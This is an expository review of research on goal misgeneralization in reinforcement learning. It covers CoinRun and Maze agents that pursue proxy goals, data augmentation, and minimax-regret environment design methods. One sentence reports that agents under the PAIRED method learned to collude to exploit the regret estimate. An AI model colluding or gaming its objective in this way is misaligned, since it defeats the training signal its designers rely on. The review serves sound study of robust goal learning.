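The figures of 2% and 20% measure different things. In Langosco and colleagues' experiment, 2% is the share of levels with a randomly placed coin, which could be anywhere the character can reach. In Shah and colleagues' experiment, 20% is the width of the zone that contained the coin in every level. They chose positions in steps of 10% of the level's length, so the coin could lie at 80%, 90% or 100%. If these positions were equally likely, about two-thirds of the training levels had the coin short of the end, which gave the agents plenty of moved coins to learn from, all close to the end.

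The camera may help explain why such a narrow zone was enough. It follows the character, so a coin three-quarters of the way through a level can look much like a coin in the middle. A network that responds to the coin in one of these places has little visual basis for responding differently in the other.

### Cheese in the corner of a maze

In Maze, another Procgen game, a mouse has to find a piece of cheese, which normally lies in a random place. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent with the cheese always in the upper right corner, then tested it with the cheese placed at random. The agent ignored the cheese and went to the corner.

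They then trained agents with the cheese at a random place within a region around that corner, and increased the size of the region from 1 to 16. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze. However, the agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. Langosco and colleagues found this somewhat surprising, because going to the corner no longer reliably led to the cheese.

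A small change in training was enough in CoinRun but not here, possibly because enlarging the region rules out "go to the corner" but leaves a more refined proxy goal, "go to the upper right region and look for the cheese there". That policy earns the full reward in training whatever the size of the region, and it fails only when the cheese lies outside. The 2% of CoinRun levels with randomly placed coins left no similar proxy goal, because the coin could be anywhere.

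This doesn't explain why the narrow zone worked for Shah and colleagues, since their agents could also have learned to look for coins only near the end. The camera may explain the difference. The screen shows the whole maze, so the agent can always see where the upper right region is, while a CoinRun agent sees only its immediate surroundings. No experiment has tested this explanation. Still, the maze result shows that a level can reveal one proxy goal while rewarding another close to it.

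### No test yet of augmentation with a moved coin

All of these agents trained with the visual variety built into the game. The moved-coin experiments did not add an augmentation method such as cutout or network randomization, which might have had a different effect. The built-in variety did not even make agents robust to every change in appearance, since altered contrast still caused the capability failure that Langosco and colleagues illustrate.

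No published study appears to have trained agents with and without an augmentation method and then moved the coin. Cobbe and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both studied augmentation in CoinRun, but left the coin at the end of the level. Laskin and colleagues found that random convolutions, colour jitter and coloured cutout improved generalization more than random cropping did in a modified CoinRun, but they did not test a moved coin either. *Efficient Scheduling of Data Augmentation* tests generalization to new backgrounds and new levels separately, but not to a moved coin.

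The closest work, *Language-Based Augmentation to Address Shortcut Learning in Object Goal Navigation* (2024), covers a different false cue. Agents that must find a named kind of object may use wall colour as a shortcut, and the paper's augmentation targets wall colour specifically. Ordinary domain randomization might also remove that shortcut, but according to the paper it is inconvenient for more intricate biases, such as a pen that always lies on a desk. The coin's position at the end of the level is a bias of this kind because it links an object to a place.

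Langosco and colleagues also suggest learning *invariant predictors*, which are features whose relation to the reward stays the same across several training environments. Such methods might help an agent learn the true cause of its reward, but they need some environments in which the false relation does not hold. If the coin is at the right-hand end in all of them, going right predicts the reward as consistently as reaching the coin does.

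The missing experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers would train agents with and without network randomization, always with the coin at the end of the level, then test them in familiar scenery with the coin moved. The coin would be visible in some runs and invisible in others.

The invisible coins matter because augmentation might increase accidental collections. An agent that survives longer passes more coins, so its score can rise even if its goal hasn't changed. If the gap between visible and invisible coins collected were larger in the augmented group, that would be evidence that visual randomization had made the agents more likely to seek the coin.

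## Maze agents that must choose between colour and shape

Langosco and colleagues also built a test in which, unlike in the moved-coin test, position gives the agent no clue. They trained an agent in Maze to reach a yellow diagonal line that could appear anywhere. They then replaced the line with two objects, a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent took the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), not counting mazes where the only way to the gem led through the red line.

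The agent has misgeneralized its goal if it was meant to collect lines, but not if it was meant to collect yellow things. Every training level rewarded both goals equally because the object was always a yellow line. Randomizing the background textures and the maze's layout and size throughout training could not separate the two goals.

### A line the agent often could not see

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) examined the original code and found that the 89% is weaker evidence than it looks. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels and shrinks the picture to 64 by 64 for the agent. In a sample of 100 levels, shrinking completely erased the line about half the time, but the gem only about 20% of the time. So in many of the tests, the agent may have gone to the gem because it was the only object in view. The gem was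 also a slightly different yellow from the training line, and the red line had a few yellow pixels.

They therefore built a simpler version, with 5 by 5 mazes, no dead ends, pure colours and objects large enough to see. Training an agent took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train over 1,000 agents and test them in more than 10 million episodes.

The researchers measured preference as the share of mazes in which an agent reached one object before the other. Agents crossed an invisible object by accident about 20% of the time, so they treated 80% as a complete preference. They measured competence by speed. A trained agent reached an object in 4 steps on average, and an agent moving at random needed 96.

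The first agent they trained, like the original, preferred the yellow gem to the red line. They then trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which determines the network's initial weights and the training levels. Most strongly preferred the gem, though several had no preference.

When a green line replaced the red one, many of the same agents switched to preferring the line over the yellow gem, while others still preferred the gem. Most of the agents remained competent. A designer who tested only with a red line would have concluded that the agents went by colour, but with a green line the conclusion would have depended on the seed.

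### One colour channel out of three

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trace most of this to how computers store colour. Each pixel has three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue, which the network receives as three separate grids. Yellow is a mixture of red and green.

| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | 255 | 255 | 0 |
| Yellow gem | 255 | 255 | 0 |
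| Red line | 255 | 0 | 0 |
| Green line | 0 | 255 | 0 |

Suppose an agent has learned to find the yellow line mainly through the green channel. Given a red line and a yellow gem, it goes to the gem, because the red line has a value of zero in that channel. Given a green line and a yellow gem, it goes to the line, which is as bright as the gem in that channel and also has the familiar shape. An agent that uses the red channel should do the reverse in both tests. Relying on one channel can therefore look like a preference for colour in one test and for shape in the other. Ramanauskas and Şimşek call the choice of channel arbitrary, since either channel was enough to earn the full reward in training.

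To check this explanation, they trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds, where the yellow line is visible only in the red and green channels. When choosing between a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. An agent's preference for green over red also helped predict whether it would choose the yellow gem over the red line (R² = 0.56).

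That leaves almost half of the variation unexplained. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape as well. Another result fits the explanation poorly. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only one channel contains any information about the line. They expected no misgeneralization, but the agents split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem. The researchers have no explanation for this result.

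### How background textures may select a goal

The agents trained with textures treated red and green lines very differently, whereas those trained on black backgrounds treated them much more alike. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspect the textures caused the difference, because the textures' colours are not spread evenly over the three channels. A background that is bright in the red channel, for example, hides a yellow line there but may leave it easy to see in the green channel, so an agent trained on many such backgrounds has a reason to use the green channel.

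If they are right, a visual nuisance influenced which goal the agent learned, even though the program randomized it and it did not affect the reward. These mazes are the best evidence so far that scenery can change which of two equally rewarded goals an agent learns, a question the CoinRun experiments left open.

The evidence is not conclusive, because Ramanauskas and Şimşek changed the backgrounds in both training and testing. Some of the difference may come from what the agents could see in the test rather than what they had learned. Training on textures and testing on black, and the reverse, would separate the two effects. They also tried grey backgrounds, on which a line is visible in all three channels. The difference between red and green lines disappeared again, as they expected, but the agents also lost much more of their competence.

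Better-balanced textures might make the choice of channel more even, as black backgrounds did, but both goals would still earn the same reward.

### One agent in 512

Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background. White is bright in all three channels, so an agent can find the line in more ways. They tested each agent with 11 pairs of objects, using 1,000 levels for each pair.

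Several of the 512 agents behaved unlike almost all the others. Only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. Another did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue, but was strongly drawn to purple lines. A third was highly competent in every test and had no colour preference.

With so many agents and measurements, a few odd values will appear by chance, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek dismiss one item on their list for that reason. But chance in the test cannot explain a strong preference across 1,000 levels. Only the seed varied between the agents, so it must have caused the difference.

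Rare preferences matter for any claim that a training method produces the right goal. If one agent in 512 has an unusual preference, a researcher who trains ten has only about a 2% chance of seeing it. However, the networks and mazes here are tiny, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek acknowledge that their environment may be too simple for agents to learn a general idea of shape.

### Shape over colour in a larger set of goals

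In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found the opposite tendency. They trained 298 agents in 8 by 8 mazes, some on a single goal and others on two goals in succession. The training goals were crosses, diamonds, pluses and rings in black, red or blue. Some mazes also contained a distractor, an object that earned no reward. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 mazes per pair. Some of these objects were green, a colour no training goal had, and some had one of two shapes that never appeared in training.

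Training did not reward the agents for choosing consistently between two unfamiliar objects, so they might have behaved erratically. To find out, Brown and Young gave each object a score s for each agent and modelled the probability that the agent chooses A over B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

When fitted to three-quarters of an agent's pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. The agents' preferences were therefore fairly coherent, even among objects they had never encountered.

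The 89.73% figure comes from watching each agent's other choices, which a designer cannot do before training. Brown and Young built a second model that predicts preferences from the training history alone. It simulates how training on a goal raises the value of that goal's features and of similar features. This model was right in 87.71% of cases, or 79.03% when they excluded episodes in which the agent reached neither object.

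Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, but not for every object. An agent trained on a red cross mostly pursued crosses, whereas one trained on a red diamond mostly pursued red things. In the fitted model, the cross was the strongest feature at 8.9, compared with 4.5 for red and 3.5 for the diamond.

Black was the weakest of the training features, at 1.6. It was also the colour of the maze walls, and agents trained on black goals generalized by shape. This makes sense, because colour does little to distinguish a black object from black walls. It also suggests that visual variety could separate two goals if the scenery included the goal's colour. For example, yellow patches on the walls of the earlier maze might have forced the agent to learn what a line looks like. Ordinary texture randomization would produce such patches only by chance.

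### Early goals persist

Brown and Young also found that agents retain preferences from an earlier goal after training on a later one. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. Across all the agents trained on two goals, features that appeared only in the first goal kept much of their value.

A shared colour made the new goal's shape harder to learn. An agent that trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value crosses far less than one that trained only on the red cross. The first agent's existing preference for red was enough to find the new goal, and the second stage of training strengthened that preference.

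If a designer discovers a colour proxy and trains the agent further, the additional levels may reinforce the proxy if they still let the agent succeed by colour. The order of the two goals mattered less overall. A version of the model that ignored the order was right 87.10% of the time, almost as often as the full model, while one that considered only the last goal was right 77.28% of the time.

### Why the two studies disagree

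Object size may be part of the reason. Each object in Brown and Young's mazes fills a 16-by-16-pixel square, whereas objects in the original yellow-line mazes often shrank to a few pixels or disappeared. But the agents in the simplified mazes could see the shapes, and most still preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

The choice of colours probably matters too. Yellow uses both the red and green channels, so an agent could learn to detect it through green alone and then fail to respond to a red line. Red and blue use one channel each, and black uses none. The shapes also differ, and a diagonal line may be a weak feature for a network, like the diamond. If so, agents would also choose colour over shape in Brown and Young's mazes.

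Brown and Young attribute the strong influence of shape to their use of a convolutional network, a type that other researchers have found to favour shape over colour. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Ramanauskas and Şimşek also used a convolutional network, though of a different design. Neither study varied these factors one at a time.

Brown and Young trained only one agent for each training history, and the earlier study shows how much the random seed can affect the result. Their averages over many agents are therefore more reliable than their individual examples. The two studies do not support a general rule that agents go by colour or that they go by shape.

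### When colour is the thing that matters

Neither Langosco and colleagues nor Ramanauskas and Şimşek tried colour augmentation, which looks like a simple way to remove an unwanted colour preference. If random convolutions had recoloured the training mazes, the line would have appeared in many colours but kept its shape. The agent would then have had to rely on shape, much as the dogs-and-cats classifier had to stop relying on brightness.

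It would be the wrong cure if the designer wanted yellow things, so the designer first has to decide whether colour is irrelevant.

*Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Machado and colleagues, 2021) measured what happens when that decision is wrong. In its jumping game, a white block moves right and must jump at exactly the right distance from an obstacle to clear it. The obstacle can be in 26 positions and the floor at 11 heights, which makes 286 versions. In the ordinary game, agents trained on 18 versions and were tested on the other 268. The obstacle was always grey, so colour was irrelevant.

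In a second game, the agent had to jump over red obstacles but run into green ones. The table shows the percentage of test tasks that agents solved. The figures for the ordinary game are for agents trained on versions spread widely over the possible positions and heights.

| Training method | Grey obstacle | Red obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Standard regularization, no augmentation | 17.8% | 19.5% |
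| Random convolution | 50.7% | 6.2% |
| Policy similarity embeddings | 33.6% | 37.9% |

Random convolution nearly tripled success when colour was irrelevant and cut it by about two-thirds when colour mattered. With green obstacles, all three methods succeeded about 100% of the time, but this takes no skill because the agent is supposed to hit them, and an agent that never jumps hits every obstacle. The agents trained with random convolution had probably learned to almost never jump, since they could no longer reliably tell the two kinds of obstacle apart.

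*Policy similarity embeddings*, the method in the last row, take the invariance from the task instead of from a designer's list. They define the distance between two situations x and y as

d(x, y) = D(π\*(x), π\*(y)) + γ · W(x′, y′)

where D measures how much the best actions differ now, and W measures the average distance, by the same definition, between the situations x′ and y′ that follow if the agent acts optimally. The discount γ makes later differences count for less. Training pushes the network to represent two situations alike when this distance is small. Two floors at different heights call for the same jump, so the network learns to ignore the height. Red and green obstacles call for different actions, so it keeps the colour.

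Combining the two methods worked best in the ordinary game, at 87.0%. But policy similarity embeddings require good policies for the training tasks and compare only those policies' behaviour. They would not determine whether an agent chooses the gem or the line, because the best route to a yellow line is the same whether the goal is "yellow" or "line".

### Choosing augmentations by their results

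Another approach is to try several augmentations during training and keep the one that works. Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020) did this for all 16 Procgen games in *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. Their program repeatedly chose among eight augmentations, including cropping, rotation, colour jitter and random convolution. It favoured those that had recently been followed by high returns, with a bonus for those it had rarely tried. The training objective also penalized the agent for acting differently on the original and altered images.

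| Method | Mean test score (plain PPO = 100) |
|---|---|
| Program chooses the augmentation | 139.7 |
| Always random cropping | 132.7 |
| Augmentation chosen at random | 103.4 |
| Network randomization | 78.0 |

Network randomization did worse here than no augmentation, although it was very successful on CoinRun's unseen themes. The comparison is somewhat unfair because agents trained on 200 levels and the test levels came from the same generator, with no themes deliberately held back. Its median score, 91.6, was also closer to plain PPO's. Still, scrambling colours and textures in every game can evidently hurt performance more than it helps.

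Other results depend on how well the augmentation matches the test. In three Procgen games, *Efficient Scheduling of Data Augmentation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that simply adding colour jitter raised scores on unseen backgrounds by an average of 16%. According to *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025), random convolution works better when the test changes colours, while blending in other images works better when the test puts a video in the background. Ma and colleagues say that colour augmentations rely on prior knowledge of how the test environment will differ from the training one.

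Automatic selection of augmentations reduces the need for such knowledge, but only for differences that affect the training return. It can reject an augmentation that hides a colour the agent needs during training. If the colour matters only after training, for example when the agent must start collecting yellow lines and leaving red ones, hiding it does not lower the training return, so automatic selection cannot detect the problem.

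### Cubes that look like the target

Brown and Berseth tested a different conflict between appearance and meaning in their simulated robot tasks. The agents trained on ordinary scenes. In one task, the robot had to push a plain blue cube onto a target of red and white rings, and the hardest texture test put a picture of the target on every face of the cube. In another, the robot had to lift a red cube to a green goal, and the test covered the cube with green dots.

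The table shows how much of its normal return each method lost when the cube's texture imitated the target.

| Task | Small image shifts | Strong augmentation | Learned masking | Separate objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift the cube | 97.0% | 94.4% | 98.1% | 55.2% |
| Poke the cube | 92.1% | 95.1% | 89.4% | 45.0% |
| Pull the cube | 71.4% | 79.0% | 46.2% | 14.4% |
| Push the cube | 94.9% | 82.7% | 67.7% | 0.4% |

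The last column shows Brown and Berseth's own method, which also had the highest return in all four tasks. The strong augmentation did not protect agents consistently better than small shifts did. There is also no sign that it made them more vulnerable, so these tests are not evidence that too much invariance does harm.

The results with the hard textures are also imperfect evidence that resemblance to the target caused the losses, because those textures were strange in other ways too. With a mild texture that did not resemble the target, the strongly augmented agent still lost 57.3% of its return when lifting the cube and 57.9% when pushing it. The larger losses with the hard texture may come from the resemblance, the unfamiliar patterns or both. For Brown and Berseth's own method, the resemblance seems to have mattered little in the lifting task, since the agent already lost 50.9% of its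 return with a mild texture.

Ignoring texture altogether would be risky because the rings help distinguish the target from the table. The agent needs to ignore the pattern on the cube but respond to the same pattern on the table, and an augmentation that scrambles the whole image treats both the same way.

Such behaviour can be hard to classify. In one failure, the table was the same blue as the cube, and the agent with learned masking moved its gripper to the target as if it were holding the cube, which was still where it had started. The agent had apparently mistaken the table for the cube and performed the second half of the task without the cube. Its movements suited the right goal, so this was not goal misgeneralization, but it was not a general loss of skill either.

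## Mazes where the revealing levels are rare: domain randomization against minimax regret

In CoinRun, agents ran past the coin far less often once 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. But a designer who has not noticed the proxy goal cannot deliberately set that percentage. Levels that penalize the proxy might make up one in a thousand of the levels a simulator generates, or one in a hundred thousand.

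In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues proved that ordinary training can leave an agent with a proxy goal when distinguishing levels are rare, and that a minimax regret objective would prevent this if training could achieve it. In their mazes, domain randomization needed about 10% distinguishing levels to avoid this in two tasks and about 1% in a third. Methods that search for levels the agent handles badly usually needed far fewer, but one of them did worse than domain randomization in the most complex task.

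### Return, regret and distinguishing levels

Let V(π; θ) be the expected return of policy π in level θ under the intended goal. For a distribution of levels Λ, V(π; Λ) is the average over levels drawn from it. The *regret* of a policy is the return it loses by not playing the level as well as possible:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

where the maximum is over all policies π′. Suppose a mouse earns 1 point for reaching a piece of cheese. If it walks past cheese that it could have reached, its regret is high. If walls seal off the cheese, the mouse earns nothing but has no regret, because no other policy would have earned anything either.

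In most training mazes the cheese is in the top left corner, so "go to the corner" is a proxy for the intended goal of reaching the cheese. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. This is true when the cheese is in the corner, because the shortest path to the corner is also the shortest path to the cheese. A level is *C-distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best intended return by more than C. For example, when the cheese is elsewhere, a mouse can go to the corner and stay there without reaching the cheese. The definition is one-sided because it is meant to capture whether training ever penalizes pursuing the proxy.

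Let α be the share of C-distinguishing levels in training and β their share in deployment, with all other levels non-distinguishing. The worrying case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

### A proxy goal can survive training on average return

Standard reinforcement learning trains a policy to maximize average return over a fixed distribution of levels. Real training stops short of the optimum, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider any policy whose average return is within a small amount δ of the best. They scale returns to between 0 and 1.

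Their theorem says that if α ≤ δ, there is a policy π that is good enough in training,

V(π; Λ_train) ≥ max V(π′; Λ_train) − δ

but that pursues the proxy goal optimally in deployment and does badly at the intended one:

V(π; Λ_deploy) < max V(π′; Λ_deploy) − βC

The proof constructs such a policy, which pursues the proxy goal in every level in a way that loses more than C in each distinguishing level. By definition, the policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels. It can lose at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is no more than δ. In deployment, it loses more than C in a share β of the levels.

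For example, let α = 0.001, and suppose a policy scores 1 on non-distinguishing levels and 0 on distinguishing ones. Its average in training is

0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 0 = 0.999

A policy that always reached the cheese would score 1, and the designer sees the trained policy score a tenth of a percentage point less. If every deployment level is distinguishing, the trained policy scores 0.

The theorem shows that such a policy can count as nearly optimal, but not that training will find it. A network's *inductive bias*, its tendency to learn some solutions more easily than others, influences which of two nearly equal policies it learns, and the theorem does not account for this. Better optimization also helps, because it reduces δ, and the theorem then applies only to smaller values of α.

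### Minimax regret does not depend on α

*Minimax expected regret* replaces the fixed distribution with an adversary, a program that chooses the levels on which the current policy has the most regret. The objective is to find the policy that does best against this adversary:

min over π of max over Λ of G(π; Λ)

In the example above, a mouse that always goes to the corner has an average regret of 0.001. Its regret against the adversary is 1, because the adversary can choose a distinguishing maze every time.

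Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy π comes within δ of the minimum, then

V(π; Λ_deploy) ≥ max V(π′; Λ_deploy) − δ

for every deployment distribution made up of levels that the adversary could have chosen. The proof is short. If the agent can see the whole level, a single policy can play every level optimally, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within δ of that has a regret of at most δ on any distribution, including the one in deployment. The share α does not appear in the result. The converse also holds: any policy that stays within δ of optimal on every distribution must meet the minimax regret standard.

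The adversary has to maximize regret rather than minimize the agent's return. When the researchers had it minimize return instead, mazes with unreachable cheese made up about 80% of its collection for most values of α, and the agents did not learn to solve even ordinary mazes.

The guarantee is weaker if the agent cannot see the whole level. Suppose the cheese lies behind one of two identical doors. No policy can have zero regret in both versions, so the adversary may keep choosing them without pushing the agent to improve on other levels. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes this kind of stagnation, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that a similar refinement of the objective could address it. This limitation applies to CoinRun, whose screen shows only part of the level, and to most robots with cameras.

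### Repainting the walls leaves α unchanged

Neither theorem is about images, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues draw no conclusion about visual nuisances. But their definitions imply one.

Suppose θ describes the layout, the dynamics and the positions of objects, while v describes the textures, colours and lighting. Suppose also that v changes neither the effects of actions nor what either goal rewards. Then, under each goal, the same actions earn the same return whether the level looks like v or v′. The best ways to pursue each goal also stay the same, so changing the appearance cannot turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one.

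The share of distinguishing levels is therefore

α = Σ P(θ) · d(θ) · Σ P(v | θ) = Σ P(θ) · d(θ)

where d(θ) is 1 if the level is distinguishing and 0 if it is not. The sum over appearances is always 1, so it drops out.

If one maze in 1,000 is distinguishing, giving each maze 50 different wall textures produces 50,000 mazes, 50 of which are distinguishing. The agent has more images of misplaced cheese to learn from, but α is still 0.001.

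The exception is a proxy goal defined by appearance. Suppose the cheese always lies on a yellow tile and the proxy goal is "go to the yellow tile". Painting the tiles at random moves the proxy's target without moving the cheese, so most mazes then distinguish the proxy goal from the true one. In the dogs-and-cats test, random convolutions worked in much the same way, changing the brightness of an image without changing the animal in it.

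The argument also depends on the agent still being able to see the objects that matter. If a texture hides the cheese, even the best image-based policy may do worse.

Even if α is unchanged, appearance may still influence which goal the agent learns, as background textures seem to have done in the yellow-line mazes.

### Three tasks without textures or lighting

To test the theory, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three tasks based on games that Langosco and colleagues had used. In all three, a mouse moves through a 13 by 13 maze where each square has a 25% chance of being a wall.

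| Task | Non-distinguishing levels | Distinguishing levels | Share α that domain randomization needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish in the same place | Cheese and dish placed separately | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys and 10 chests | 10 keys and 3 chests | About 10% |

These categories are approximate. A maze with unreachable cheese, for example, is non-distinguishing wherever the cheese lies.

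In Cheese on a Dish, the mouse earns reward only for the cheese, but reaching the dish also ends the episode. In Keys and Chests, it earns reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Collecting every key helps the mouse open more chests when keys are scarce, but with ten keys and three chests, a mouse that values keys for their own sake wastes time on detours.

The agents received each maze as a stack of 15 by 15 grids of ones and zeros rather than a picture. One grid marked the walls, another the mouse, and others the remaining objects. There were no textures, colours or lights to randomize, so "domain randomization" here has the broad sense of repeatedly drawing new walls, starting positions and object positions. The experiments therefore test how agents cope with rare changes to the goal, not whether visual randomization helps them.

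The researchers trained agents with PPO for 200 million time steps, or 400 million in Keys and Chests. They varied α from 0.00001 to 0.1, with 0 and 1 for comparison, and tested the agents on levels from the distinguishing generator.

### How many distinguishing levels domain randomization needed

When α was below the values in the table, agents trained with domain randomization did well on non-distinguishing levels but poorly on distinguishing ones. This was goal misgeneralization rather than capability failure, because the agents still reliably reached the corner or the dish in the two cheese tasks and tended to carry surplus keys in Keys and Chests.

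The agents did encounter distinguishing levels in training. Each batch ran 256 mazes in parallel for 128 steps, so if every batch used new mazes, 200 million steps covered about 1.5 million of them. An α of 1% then means roughly 15,000 distinguishing mazes, which was not enough in Cheese in the Corner. The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a safe rule for other tasks.

Longer training helped domain randomization a little. In Cheese on a Dish with α = 0.001, it gradually stopped misgeneralizing as training continued past 200 million steps. But at lower values of α, it still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most of the regret-based methods did after 200 million. The improvement fits the theory, since longer training should reduce δ.

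The thresholds also depend on what the agent observes. In the main version of Cheese on a Dish, the researchers marked the dish with six identical grids and the cheese with only one, to make the proxy goal easier to learn. With a single grid for the dish, domain randomization was fairly robust even at small values of α, and adding more grids made it much more likely to misgeneralize.

This change affected only the observations and left α the same. It is further evidence that how a scene is presented can influence which goal an agent learns. But the researchers deliberately made one object more prominent, whereas random repainting could make either object easier to detect.

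### Searching for levels with high regret

Methods for *unsupervised environment design* adjust the training levels to the agent's current weaknesses. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) introduced PAIRED, which trains a level generator alongside two agents. Calculating regret requires the best possible return, which is usually unknown, so PAIRED estimates regret as the gap between the two agents' returns. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), this estimate gives the generator an incentive to help the stronger agent succeed instead of setting a fair test, and the agents learned to collude.

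Abdel Sadek and colleagues used two later methods that do not train a generator. The simpler one is robust prioritized level replay, a version of *prioritized level replay* (PLR) from Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*. It keeps a buffer of levels, 4,096 in these experiments, and alternates at random between two steps:

1. **Search:** the agent plays newly generated levels without learning from them. The program estimates its regret on each and keeps those with the highest estimates.
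2. **Replay:** the agent plays levels from the buffer and learns from them. The program then updates its estimates.

A mouse that always goes to the corner has little regret when the cheese is there, so those mazes drop out of the buffer. Mazes with the cheese elsewhere stay in and keep coming up until the mouse learns to find the cheese.

It may seem wasteful not to learn from the new levels, but they pull the policy back toward whatever works in typical levels. Jiang and colleagues analysed an agent that learns from replayed levels with probability p and from new random levels otherwise. If training reaches an equilibrium, the agent's worst-case regret is within

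2 · (B⁺ − B⁻) · (1 − p)

of the lowest possible, where B⁺ and B⁻ are the highest and lowest returns. With returns between 0 and 1 and p = 0.5, this margin is 1, which guarantees nothing. Learning only from replayed levels removes the margin.

PLR can replay only levels that the random generator has already produced. ACCEL, a method from *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), also edits the levels it has just replayed and keeps the edited versions if their estimated regret is high. It relies on similar levels having similar regret. In the main maze experiments, the edits could add or remove walls and move the mouse's starting position, but could not move the cheese. ACCEL could therefore make many variants of a distinguishing maze once it had found one, but could not turn an ordinary maze into a distinguishing one.

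The researchers combined both methods with two ways of estimating regret. The *max-latest* estimate subtracts the agent's current average return on a level from the best return it has achieved there. The *oracle* estimate replaces that best return with the true maximum, which a program calculates from the maze. Designers would rarely have an oracle for a realistic task, so the oracle estimate mainly shows what better estimates could achieve.

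With one exception in Keys and Chests, both methods trained on distinguishing levels more often than domain randomization did. In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method generalized correctly at α = 0.01, where domain randomization failed, and some also did at lower values. ACCEL with the oracle was highly robust in all three tasks at every positive α tested. At the lowest value, 0.00001, the random generator would have supplied only about 16 distinguishing mazes in all of training for each cheese task.

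PLR with the max-latest estimate was the least robust of the regret-based combinations. Every combination except ACCEL with the oracle had a threshold below which its agents misgeneralized, although the minimax theorem has no such threshold. The theorem assumes an adversary that can find the worst levels, and these programs often could not. When the researchers moved the cheese to each of 122 positions in one fixed maze, some agents also failed to collect it in particular places.

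All methods learned from the same number of time steps, but the regret-based ones needed extra play to evaluate levels. In the cheese tasks, they took about 80 minutes per run, compared with 40 for domain randomization. The extra computation does not seem to explain their advantage, since domain randomization still trailed most of them in Cheese on a Dish after training for 7.5 times as many steps.

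### When training contains no distinguishing levels

If α is zero, PLR cannot find any distinguishing levels, and neither can ACCEL if its edits leave the cheese in place. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested a version of ACCEL whose last edit always moved the cheese to a random position. This version filled its buffer with distinguishing levels and could prevent goal misgeneralization even at α = 0.

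However, the agent did not learn the intended goal from ordinary mazes. ACCEL's edits supplied the variation that the random generator lacked. Although the researchers did not have to identify "go to the corner" as the proxy goal, they did have to make the cheese's position editable.

They also tried edits that could move the cheese but returned it to the corner with probability 1 − α. This version did worse than the one that never moved the cheese. When α is small, nearly all of its edits turn a distinguishing maze back into an ordinary one, so the method cannot build on the few distinguishing mazes it finds.

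### Cheese confined near the corner

In another test, the distinguishing mazes had cheese only within a square region around the top left corner. The researchers varied the region's size, then tested the agents with cheese anywhere in the maze.

Domain randomization scored poorly whatever the size of the region. The regret-based methods trained on the distinguishing mazes more often and in some cases produced agents that looked for cheese across the whole maze. The minimax theorem does not guarantee this wider search, because no mazes with distant cheese were available in training. The network had to generalize from nearby positions to distant ones, as Shah and colleagues' CoinRun agents did after training with coins in the last 20% of the level.

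In Langosco and colleagues' maze experiment, agents kept using location as a proxy until the region around the corner was quite large. The new result suggests that a small region does not make this kind of proxy inevitable, and that how often an agent practises with moved cheese also matters.

### Keys and Chests

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with the max-latest estimate did worse than domain randomization. Abdel Sadek and colleagues attribute this to the estimate, which uses the best return the agent has achieved in place of the best possible return. This works well only if the agent sometimes plays well, and with just three chests in the maze, the agent is unlikely to open them quickly by chance.

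Suppose an agent could open three chests but has never opened more than one, and still opens one on average. If we ignore the small discount for delay, its true regret is 3 − 1 = 2. The max-latest estimate is 1 − 1 = 0, so the program discards the level as if the agent had nothing to learn from it. This error is less likely in the cheese tasks, because a mouse may reach the cheese once by chance, which shows that the level is solvable.

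ACCEL's edits seem to have made the problem worse, because they create more of whatever levels score highly, and here the scores were misleading. ACCEL did well on the same task when it used the oracle. But the oracle has to compare 21,600 orders for collecting keys and chests in each maze, which is feasible only because the game is small and its rules are known.

Researchers are still working on how to estimate regret. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) tested agents in mazes where a locked door sometimes blocked the only route to the goal. Few randomly generated mazes required the key, and agents trained using PLR with either of two standard regret estimates did extremely poorly on test mazes that required it. PLR did much better with a new estimate, which is high when the agent ends up with less reward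 than it had predicted along the way. A trained generator that builds the maze as the agent explores did better still, especially in larger mazes, but training took about four times as long.

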